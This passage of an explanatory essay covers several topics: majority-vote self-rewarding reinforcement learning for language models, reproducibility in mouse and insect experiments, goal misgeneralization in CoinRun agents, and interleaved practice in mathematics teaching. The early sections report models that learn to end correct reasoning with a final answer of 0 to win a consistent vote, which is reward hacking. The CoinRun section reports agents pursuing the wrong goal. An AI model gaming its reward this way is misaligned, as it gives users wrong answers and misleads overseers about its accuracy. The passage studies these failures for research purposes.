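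Yang and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-7B's agreement and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, during training. They measured agreement as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster with the majority-vote reward than with a reward based on true answers. Under majority voting, it soon approached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off too, around step 125. In their main results, the majority-vote reward raised the base model's accuracy on these problems from 7.5 to 22 per cent, while the reward based on true answers raised it to 63 per cent.

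The researchers attribute the stall to the model learning to be consistent, whether or not it is right. They acknowledge that Zuo and colleagues were more optimistic and took "lucky hits" as evidence that a mistaken vote can still give useful negative feedback. Suppose the leading wrong answer has a probability of 0.15, the right one has 0.10, and the other 0.75 is spread over many wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but three quarters of the responses give other wrong answers and correctly receive no reward. In the simple update, though, the probability of the right answer still falls from 0.10 to 0.094, and the scattered wrong answers also become less likely. The feedback can only be useful if what the model learns on one question carries over to others.

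In other experiments, accuracy fell. Rahman and colleagues trained several models from the Qwen and Llama families on 1,024 problems each. With a majority-vote reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved and remained stable, on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science but collapsed after about 500 steps.

The paper prints two of the model's responses from step 846. In one, the model had to calculate how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given strength. It worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave its final answer as 0. In the other, it had to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction proportional to its speed. It derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward of 1.0 because all the other responses to each question had also ended in 0.

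Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, found the same behaviour in a model trained by majority vote. It simplified a nested fraction to 109/33, added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then concluded that the sum was 0. They credit Shafayat and colleagues (2025) with observing that a model can converge on a consistent but wrong answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warn that a model can exploit a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Any other constant would earn the same reward.

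These models could evidently still do at least some of the reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training could change the last line without improving or damaging the earlier lines. A person who read the whole response would notice the fault immediately, but someone who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that the model had become useless.

The studies differ on how common such failures are. Rahman and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its majority-vote reward kept rising. In the *Co-rewarding* experiments, the same model improved from 39.2 to 46.8 per cent on MATH-500 with a majority-vote reward, nearly matching the 47.0 per cent it reached with true answers. Those experiments used 7,500 training problems from a different source than Rahman and colleagues used. With another set of about 14,100 problems, the model reached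 only 42.8 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on the training questions as well as the model, and probably also on when training stops.

A model's training before reinforcement learning also affects the result. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with fully written-out reasoning. Training by majority vote then produced modest gains, which were larger if the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text. Training on the solutions without the reasoning did not help, even when the model had been trained on that text. The researchers conclude that a model needs to reach its answers through reasoning that supports them before it can learn much from a signal as weak as majority vote.

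### Why wrong votes can cancel out

TTRL worked so well that it poses a puzzle if voting on a wrong answer makes that answer more likely. Wilson and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes from looking at one question at a time. A training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to a single set of parameters. The adjustment from any one question has little influence, even on how the model later answers that question. For batches of 64 to 128 questions, it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change.

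In the first batch of 256 questions used to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76. According to a first-order estimate, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of those 76, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of the wrong vote.

Whether this happens depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Treat each question's contribution to an update as a vector, with a typical length of s, and let ρ be the average alignment between the contributions of different questions. ρ is roughly the average cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they share no direction and 1 if they are identical. For a batch of B questions, the squared length of the total is

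Bs²(1 + (B − 1)ρ)

If each contribution has length 1 and ρ = 0, a batch of 256 gives a total of length 16, and a batch a hundred times larger gives 160. If ρ = 0.02, the totals are about 40 and 3,600. So in a large enough batch, a useful signal whose contributions are even slightly aligned will outweigh errors whose contributions are not aligned, however many wrong votes there are.

The measurements fit this account. The average cosine between the true-answer contributions of two questions was 0.022 where the vote was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors that voting introduced had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a purely random reward.

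The researchers then compared the total updates on five models. Two updates based on true answers to different questions are never quite parallel, because each is partly shaped by its particular questions. The cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, and updates based on votes were about as close to updates based on true answers. Wilson and colleagues used Spearman's correction for attenuation to remove the effect of this noise, and estimated that the cosine between the expected vote-based and truth-based updates was 1, within the margin of error, for every model.

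Two controls separate the effect of the number of reward errors from the effect of their structure. In one, the researchers started from correct rewards and flipped a random fraction of them, giving some right responses 0 and some wrong ones 1. In the other, they flipped about the same fraction by applying one rule to every question, taking the reward away from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-answer update, measured on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

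| Rewards flipped (per cent, approximate) | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A short calculation explains the random column. If each reward r is 0 or 1 and flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r. The constant ε disappears when training subtracts the mean reward, leaving the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30 per cent of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40 per cent as large but points the same way. The length rule makes the same kind of mistake on every question, so its errors add up. At 30 per cent, they turned the update slightly away from the correct direction.

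Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5 per cent of responses in this test, and its corrected cosine was 0.997. A low error rate alone would not explain that, since the length rule did serious damage at about 10 per cent. Alignment isn't the only thing that matters, however. When errors are aligned, the part of the update that points in the wrong direction approaches, as a share of the correct update,

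ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g)

where ε is now the fraction of questions with a wrong vote, the subscript e refers to the errors and g to the true-answer contributions. Rare or small errors therefore do less harm even if they all point the same way. This may be why a learned reward model in the same test reached 0.98, although its errors were at least as aligned as those of the length rule.

The noisy-label tests by Rahman and colleagues suggest something similar. For a chosen fraction of 2,048 questions, they replaced the true answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept it fixed during training. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once 50 per cent were wrong. So training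 often still worked with many wrong labels when the errors were specific to individual questions.

Sharing parameters also explains how voting can exceed the ceiling. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems outside its training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, so the model had learned something from other questions that helped with these.

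Training on true answers still improved accuracy more. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote training and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. The difference was smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points with majority-vote training and about 26 with true answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give in one attempt what it could previously reach by voting. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so the gap probably does not come from errors that fail to cancel within a batch.

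One possible cause is that errors build up from step to step. The average cosine between the errors of different steps was only 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-answer updates, but that was enough for the errors to accumulate slightly faster than by chance. The discrepancy between the majority-vote reward and accuracy also grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run, but stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 in the true-answer run.

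These training runs lasted 20 steps and used only one model, so they cannot rule out the collapses that other researchers saw after hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. After step 15, the output of the majority-vote run became sharply more random, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that stage.

Their theory suggests how a collapse could start. A habit of ending with 0 can produce the same error on many questions. If 0 wins the vote on a few questions, the update may make it a more likely answer to others and help it win those votes later. Nobody has traced this process in the collapsed models, but it would explain why voting can work for a while and then fail on almost every question. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble where misconceptions are widespread or where training returns to the same questions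 until errors accumulate. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so repetition might explain the stall that Yang and colleagues observed.

### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

Zhang and colleagues developed Co-rewarding to prevent collapse by taking the vote from a source other than the responses that receive the reward. The method has three versions.

In Version I, another language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question so that it looks different but has the same answer. The model in training answers both phrasings, and the answer that wins the vote on each becomes the target for the other. A mistake caused by the original wording is then rewarded only if the model also makes it on the rewrite.

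Version II keeps the original question but takes the vote from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. At each early step, the teacher's parameters become a mixture of about 99 per cent of their old values and 1 per cent of the student's. The student's share shrinks to about 0.01 per cent during training. If the student suddenly starts to answer 0, the teacher will keep voting for other answers for some time, and the student will lose reward. Version III combines the first two versions, using the teacher's vote on one phrasing as the target for the student's responses to the other.

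The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k, the set of about 14,100 problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Co-rewarding I | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Co-rewarding II | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
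| Co-rewarding III | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

Versions II and III did much better than plain voting, and beat training with true answers on GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning to present answers in the form the grader expects. The model already solved 71 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, so weak arithmetic was probably not why it failed three quarters of the much easier GSM8K. On the two harder sets, training with true answers beat the best version by about four percentage points.

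Version I remained stable on one training set but collapsed on DAPO-14k. The researchers suggest that its stability may depend on how varied the rewritten questions are. Most of its benefit also seems to come from the extra questions rather than from cross-checking. In a control, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the original questions and the rewrites, but let each phrasing use its own vote. Accuracy on GSM8K was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 for version I and 89.8 for voting on the original questions alone. Cross-checking did add about a point on MATH-500 and 1.5 points on AMC.

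Version II stayed stable in all the reported runs, but a slow teacher mainly delays failure. If the teacher kept 99 per cent of its parameters at every step, half of its original weight would be gone after about 69 steps. At 99.99 per cent, this would take about 6,900 steps. A student that drifted gradually towards a shared error could still pull the teacher towards the same error.

Freezing the teacher completely would break the loop, but it can also make training less effective. On DAPO-14k, a frozen teacher lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 80.6 to 78.0 per cent on MATH-500 and from 94.0 to 88.4 per cent on GSM8K. Wilson and colleagues found a similar problem when they took votes from the original, untrained model. These votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced a much weaker version of the correct update. The teacher has to follow the student closely enough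 to remain useful, which also exposes it to the student's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues tried a more direct approach, giving less weight to questions whose responses contained very few distinct answers. Agreement then rose more slowly and levelled off lower, but average accuracy improved by less than one percentage point on each of the five models. Discouraging agreement can delay a collapse, but it provides no information about which answer is right.

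The same limit applies to Co-rewarding. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The student and teacher start from the same parameters, and the same model answers both phrasings of a question. If that model had a misconception before training and makes the same mistake however the question is worded, all three versions of Co-rewarding will reward the mistake.

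## Results that hold only under uniform conditions: laboratory mice and trained agents

Answers from one language model can agree because they share a mistake. Measurements from one animal laboratory have a similar weakness, because all the mice eat the same food, hear the same noises and meet the same handlers. If a drug works only under those conditions, testing another hundred mice there will not show this limitation.

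### Why laboratories keep their mice alike

Researchers usually order mice of a single inbred strain, which are almost identical genetically, and keep them in the same kind of cage on the same diet. This removes differences between animals that have nothing to do with the treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs roughly

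n = 16σ²/δ²

animals in each group, where σ is the standard deviation between animals. Suppose a drug lets mice balance on a rotating rod for 3 seconds longer. If individual mice vary with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the experiment needs about 64 mice per group. Halving that variation cuts the number to about 16.

Researchers are under pressure to use uniform animals. As *Can animal data predict human outcome?* (Martić-Kehl, Schibli and Schubiger, 2012) points out, authorities want small groups for ethical reasons while most journals want statistically significant results, and uniform animals make it easier to satisfy both. Standardising procedures is also part of good experimental practice. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* lists failure to do so among the causes of distorted findings, alongside poor randomisation and blinding.

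In 2000 the animal welfare scientist Hanno Würbel used the term "standardisation fallacy" for the mistake of taking low variation within one laboratory as a sign that a result will hold in others. Richter, Garner and Würbel (2009) warned in *Environmental standardization* that highly uniform experiments may reveal local "truths" that do not apply elsewhere.

Standardisation can even increase disagreement between laboratories. Suppose the drug adds 6 seconds for mice aged eight weeks and 14 seconds for mice aged sixteen weeks. Two laboratories that each test both ages will get scattered results that average about 10 seconds. If one uses only the younger mice and the other only the older mice, each will get less scattered results, but their averages will differ by 8 seconds.

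### Three laboratories, one protocol

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, tested whether laboratories could avoid such disagreements by standardising in the same way. They ran six behavioural tests in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. Each laboratory used 128 mice, 16 from each of eight genetic groups: six inbred strains, a hybrid, and a knockout strain lacking the gene for one serotonin receptor. The researchers matched the apparatus, food, bedding, lighting schedule and days for changing cages. Testing began in all three places on the same morning, between 8.30 and 9.00 local time.

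Behaviour still differed between laboratories on nearly every measure. Mice in Edmonton, for example, were more active on average than those elsewhere. A general shift like this has little effect on comparisons between strains because it cancels out, like the constant error of the nursery scale.

However, on several tests the differences between strains also varied between laboratories. In an open arena, knockout mice travelled further than normal mice in Albany and especially in Portland, but not in Edmonton. Whether a researcher concluded that the missing gene affects activity would therefore have depended on where they worked. Earlier research had also found, in a result replicated four times, that the knockout mice drink much more alcohol than normal ones, but none of the three laboratories reproduced this.

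Other results were stable. Alcohol consumption followed the same overall pattern across strains in all three places, perhaps because the mice drank in their home cages over several days with very little handling. Crabbe and colleagues concluded that very large genetic differences are robust, but that smaller ones, which probably include most effects of knocking out a single gene, can depend on the laboratory. They could not identify what caused the differences between laboratories. They had not matched the experimenters, for example, and the one in Edmonton wore a respirator throughout because of a severe allergy to mice.

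### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose the drug adds 7, 9, 11 and 13 seconds in four laboratories, an average of 10. Within each laboratory, mice vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and half of the mice receive the drug. The table shows the 95 per cent confidence interval each laboratory would report if its estimate exactly equalled its local effect.

| Laboratory | Local effect | Interval with 24 mice | Interval with 192 mice |
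|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 6.1 to 7.9 |
| B | 9 | 6.5 to 11.5 | 8.1 to 9.9 |
| C | 11 | 8.5 to 13.5 | 10.1 to 11.9 |
| D | 13 | 10.5 to 15.5 | 12.1 to 13.9 |

With 24 mice, the intervals from laboratories A and D miss the average effect of 10, and with 192 mice, all four intervals miss it. The extra mice make each laboratory's estimate of its local effect more precise but don't bring that effect closer to the average.

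Now suppose the four laboratories each test six of the 24 mice and again get estimates of 7, 9, 11 and 13. An analysis that treats these as four samples from a wider population of laboratories gives an average of 10 and an interval from 5.9 to 14.1. That interval is wider than any of the single-laboratory intervals, but it contains the right value.

The average is the right value only if researchers want to know what the drug does across laboratories. For someone interested only in mice kept as they are in laboratory D, the right value is 13. But a treatment whose effect depends on one laboratory's bedding is unlikely to help patients much.

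In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) estimated how often this happens with real data. They combined 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage in rodents after a stroke, and treated the average reduction of 47.8 per cent as the true effect. They then simulated new experiments. For a single-laboratory experiment, they picked one of the studies at random and drew values for 12 treated and 12 untreated animals from distributions with that study's averages and spreads. For a multi-laboratory experiment, they divided 24 animals among two, three or four of the studies. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times.

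| Laboratories | Intervals containing the true effect (per cent) | Experiments finding no significant effect (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 18 |
| 2 | 73 | 14 |
| 3 | 83 | 13 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 |

Even with four laboratories, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect less than 95 per cent of the time, but adding a second laboratory to the first closed more than half of the gap. As in the example above, using more animals in a single laboratory made its intervals narrower and less likely to contain the true effect. The researchers repeated the analysis for 12 other treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer, using 440 studies in all, and every time the intervals contained the true effect more often with more laboratories.

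When there are few animals, spreading them across laboratories makes an experiment more likely to miss a real effect. With 12 animals in total, the share of experiments that missed the effect of cooling rose from 30 per cent with one laboratory to 36 per cent with three. Voelkl and colleagues therefore recommend multi-laboratory designs only where a single-laboratory experiment of the same size would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

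The simulation probably exaggerates how much cooperating laboratories would differ, because each "laboratory" was a separate published study, and the studies also differed in strain, species and procedure. The true effect is also uncertain, since journals may have favoured studies with large effects. Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but saw no evidence that correcting for it would make the studies agree more closely.

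### Varying conditions on purpose

Most researchers cannot recruit three other laboratories for every experiment, but they can vary the conditions within their own, in the hope that their mice will represent a wider range of circumstances. In an early test across four replicate experiments, varying just two factors made the results almost perfectly reproducible.

Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, then tried this in six real laboratories. Each laboratory compared two strains twice, once under uniform conditions and once under varied ones, using 32 mice each time (384 in total). In the uniform version, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the varied version, they were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures. The researchers recorded 29 measures of behaviour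 and examined how much the difference between the strains changed from one laboratory to another. They did not calculate how often each design captured a true effect.

The strain differences were slightly more consistent in the varied version. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and not significant once the analysis allowed for the position of the cages on the rack (p = 0.076). Results still differed substantially between laboratories. In the varied version, one strain explored a new object for much longer than the other in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich. Using two ages and two kinds of cage furniture evidently did not cover whatever differed between the two laboratories.

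The choice of what to vary is therefore crucial, and researchers have had trouble finding a good candidate. Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, tested mice of two strains in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. On several measures, one strain seemed more anxious than the other earlier in the day, but the difference had vanished by the afternoon. When the researchers regrouped the data into simulated experiments that each combined two testing times, the results agreed better than those of experiments run at a single time. This was almost inevitable, because the single-time experiments differed mainly in testing time, which the regrouping mixed, so the improvement does not show that varying the time of day would make results from separate laboratories agree.

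Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings*, tested both deliberately varying the conditions and the opposite approach of making laboratories more alike. Seven laboratories gave mice a drug that makes them run more and measured how far they travelled. When each laboratory followed its own protocol, differences in the drug's effect between laboratories accounted for 29 per cent of the total variance. With a shared protocol, this fell to 8 per cent. When the laboratories followed the shared protocol but deliberately varied the lighting and the time of testing, it was 14 per cent, so the variation brought no further improvement. Neither lighting nor time of testing had much influence on how far the mice ran.

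This is good evidence that shared protocols can help, and it qualifies the pessimism that followed the 1999 study. But the drug's effect was strong enough for every laboratory to detect with its own protocol, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the small effects that had troubled Crabbe and colleagues. A shared protocol can also produce agreement by narrowing the conditions tested. If both laboratories in the earlier example test only eight-week-old mice, they will both report 6 seconds, and neither will discover that the drug works better in older animals.

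In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023) varied the origin of the mice. Six laboratories each tested one group from a single breeding site and another drawn from five other sites. The same experimenter travelled to all six with the same equipment. On average across 14 measures, 76 per cent of the laboratories' estimates from the mixed groups fell within the 95 per cent interval for the overall average, compared with 74 per cent from the uniform groups, a negligible difference. The breeding site explained only 4 per cent of the variation, while the laboratory explained 11 per cent, so mixing the mice could do little about differences that arose mainly after they arrived.

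The same difficulties arise with insects. Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, ran experiments on sawfly larvae, grasshoppers and flour beetles in three laboratories, with a shared protocol for each species. They compared four measures from each laboratory, 12 results in all, with the averages across laboratories. Ten results matched the overall finding on whether there was a significant effect, eight had intervals containing the overall effect size, and seven met both criteria. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each result contributed to the average it was compared with.

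The grasshoppers produced the most consistent results. An earlier study had found that green grasshoppers are more likely than brown ones to sit on green backgrounds. None of the three laboratories found this, so their results agreed perfectly with one another but contradicted the original. The researchers had changed the cages and backgrounds since that first study. They suggest that the wild-caught grasshoppers may have been varied enough to give representative results, but note that consistency may be easier to achieve when there is no effect to measure. Without the grasshoppers, only four of the nine remaining results met both criteria.

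Another approach uses variation that laboratories cannot control. Karp, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy*, divided cancer experiments in one laboratory into three independent batches, each with six to eight mice per group. The experiment then includes unnoticed environmental changes between batches, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand which factor matters. The analysis must account for the batches, and a treatment effect that varies between them will reach significance less often. Karp and colleagues argue that the design still saves animals overall, because researchers have less need to repeat the whole experiment with larger groups.

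Some multi-laboratory projects now combine both approaches. The sepsis study protocol in *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* prescribes the same procedures, supplies and source of mice at every laboratory, but includes both sexes and does not standardise the buildings or the staff's experience. This seems sensible, because the evidence for removing accidental differences in technique is clearer than the evidence for any particular way of adding variety.

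### Agents that learn the levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns to choose actions, and its performance can also depend on the conditions it was trained in. For years, researchers commonly tested agents on the same games used to train them, so a high score could reflect either a general skill or a memorised sequence of moves.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they haven't trained on. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of the level, and a program can generate as many different levels as needed. The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on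 familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The agents that did best on new levels had trained on an unlimited supply of levels.

Training on more levels does not help if they all have the same misleading feature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

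This differs from exploiting a faulty grader, because the reward was correct in every training level. The problem was that the coin was always on the right, so the levels could not separate the goal of reaching the coin from the cue of its position. Adding more such levels would not help, just as adding more eight-week-old mice to an experiment would not reveal that an effect depends on age. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

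### Randomised training environments

Developers can vary the features of a training environment, a method called domain randomisation. It is especially useful for robots, because developers train many of them in simulators that never match the real world exactly. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. In the simulator, they varied friction, the weight and size of the objects, and other physical properties. A controller that can cope with all of these variations may also cope with the real hand.

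On the real robot, the controller trained with these variations managed a median of 13 successive rotations before failing, while one trained without them managed a median of zero. But the controller trained with variations needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a similar level of performance in simulation, compared with about three years for the one trained without them. A developer who looked only at simulator performance early in training would therefore have preferred the controller that failed on the real robot. Varied practice can make pupils look worse in a similar way.

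Randomisation can still fail if the informative cases are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1 per cent of levels, and the agent earns 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the misplaced coins earns 0.99 on average. Learning to look for the coin can add at most 0.01, so training to maximise average reward only weakly favours it.

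One alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In the example, regret is 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual ones. A method that selects levels with high regret will therefore present the unusual ones much more often than 1 per cent of the time, until the agent learns to solve them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot fail in this way, whereas one that nearly maximises its average reward can. In their experiments in simple grid worlds, agents trained with ordinary randomisation learned the wrong goal when the informative levels were rare. Regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal solution.

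Regret is difficult to calculate in practice because it requires knowing the best possible reward, which developers usually have to estimate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the estimates existing methods used tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret. As a result, the agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

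## Uniform lessons and practice: performance now and learning later

Pupils can also spend much of their practice on things they have already mastered. After a lesson on Pythagoras' theorem, a typical worksheet contains a dozen problems that all require the theorem. By the fifth problem, most of the class will be getting them right, and a teacher walking round the room will see pages of correct answers.

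These answers show performance, which *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes from learning. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice. Learning is a relatively permanent change in understanding or skill, which shows in what pupils remember weeks later and how they handle new problems. If learning is the goal, performance is a proxy, and according to Soderstrom and Bjork an unreliable one. People and animals can learn without visibly improving during training, and they can improve a great deal then without learning much that lasts.

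### Knowing the method in advance

To solve a mathematics problem, a pupil has to choose a method and then carry it out. A worksheet on Pythagoras' theorem removes the first step because, as Rohrer, Dedrick and Stershic (2014) point out in *Interleaved Practice Improves Mathematics Learning*, pupils know which strategy they need before they read the problem. In an exam, a triangle like those on the worksheet might instead require trigonometry or the formula for area.

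Let c be the probability that a pupil chooses the right method and e the probability of then carrying it out correctly. The pupil's expected score is e on the uniform worksheet but ce on a mixed test. A pupil with e = 0.9 and c = 0.3 gets 90 per cent on the worksheet and 27 per cent on the test. A classmate with e = 0.8 and c = 0.8 does worse on the worksheet, with 80 per cent, but better on the test, with 64 per cent.

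Blocked practice groups problems of the same kind together, while mixed or interleaved practice shuffles them. *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) compared the two in college students learning to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. During practice, the blocked group got 89 per cent of the problems right and the mixed group 60 per cent. On a test a week later, the blocked group scored 20 per cent and the mixed group 63 per cent.

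The blocked group's test score is close to the 22 per cent they would have got by choosing among the four formulas at random and applying them as accurately as before (0.25 × 0.89). But they may also have forgotten the formulas, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the total score.

Shuffling a whole course also spreads each kind of problem over a longer period, which helps even without mixing. In another experiment, Rohrer and Taylor used only one kind of problem, and students did much better a week later if they had spaced out their practice. Rohrer (2009) concludes in *The Effects of Spacing and Mixing Practice Problems* that spacing helps students remember a method, while mixing helps them recognise when to use it.

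Variety can help even when there is no method to choose. Kerr and Booth (1978), in *Specific and varied practice of motor skill*, gave 64 children an unfamiliar throwing task at the start and end of a 12-week physical education programme. Some of the 8-year-olds practised only from three feet, the distance used in the final test. Others practised from two feet and four feet but never from three, yet they did better on the test. Throwing from several distances may teach a child how the effort needed changes with distance, whereas repeating one throw mainly teaches that throw. Later experiments on motor skills gave mixed results, and in some, practising the exact task on the test worked better.

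The best-known classroom evidence comes from *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020). Two groups, totalling 787 seventh-grade pupils in 54 classes, worked on the same problems over about four months, but one group's assignments mixed different kinds of problem much more. On an unannounced test a month later, that group averaged 61 per cent and the other 38 per cent, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. What Works Clearinghouse (2020), which reviews education research for the US government, found that the trial met its standards without reservations. The test was also more informative because it was unannounced, so teachers and pupils could not prepare for it as they do for high-stakes tests.

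A mixed test favours people who have practised on mixed problems, but school exams and practical uses of mathematics also mix kinds of problem. A test made up entirely of Pythagoras problems, and labelled as such, would measure a skill that pupils rarely need outside worksheets.

### Where mixing helps less

The benefit of mixing depends on the material. In *Similarity matters*, Brunmair and Richter (2019) combined 238 results from 59 studies and found an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations for mixed practice, enough to move an average learner in the blocked group to about the 66th percentile of that group. The advantage was 0.67 for paintings and 0.34 for mathematics. Explanatory texts and tastes showed no clear difference, and for words, blocked practice was better by 0.39.

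Mixing helped more when the categories resembled one another and when the material was complex. This makes sense if mixing helps mainly by drawing attention to differences. Someone learning to recognise two painters with similar styles needs to know what sets them apart, which is easier to notice when their pictures alternate.

Classroom studies also tend to favour mixing. *Retrieval, Distributed and Interleaved Practice in the Classroom*, a systematic review of 29 articles published up to June 2020, found fairly consistent benefits from mixed practice and from making pupils recall what they had learned. The benefits of spacing were less consistent.

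A larger American trial suggests that the effect in mathematics may be much smaller than in the 2020 trial. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results for 813 pupils in 51 classes across eight school districts, who practised on an online platform. On a test four weeks after the last assignment, the mixed group was ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant result (p = 0.05). These figures cover two of the three planned cohorts, so the estimate may still change. The trial lasted a year instead of half a year and included a wider range of schools, so it is a better guide to what an ordinary school could expect.

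A test given a few weeks after practice can also overstate lasting gains. In *A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (2023, revised 2026), Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues randomly assigned fifth-grade mathematics classes in 62 Nigerian primary schools to a year of blocked or mixed practice. Teachers in both groups demonstrated the same number and kinds of examples, and pupils did the same number of problems. In the mixed classes, roughly half of the pupils' problems usually came from other topics covered that term.

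Pupils in the mixed classes were ahead by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tests of each term's material, but by only 0.03 on a test of the whole year's material (95 per cent confidence interval −0.28 to 0.34). The termly and year-end effects differed significantly (p = 0.02).

In the blocked classes, pupils who did well on the termly tests also tended to do well on the year-end test. Kremer and colleagues used this relation to predict the year-end gain from mixing based on the termly gains, and got 0.24 standard deviations. The estimated year-end gain was far lower, at 0.03, though its confidence interval includes 0.24. If the estimate is about right, this is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because the termly tests predicted year-end results well until an intervention raised termly scores in a way that didn't last.

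The pupils in the mixed classes may have forgotten what they had learned, or those in the blocked classes may have caught up. Kremer and colleagues think forgetting played a minor role. All the pupils had weekly revision lessons and up to eight tests before the final one, so the blocked classes also got a good deal of spaced and mixed practice. Pupils in the blocked classes even did better on the year-end test than on the second- and third-term tests. But the schools recorded only total scores, so the researchers could not check how well pupils remembered material from each term.

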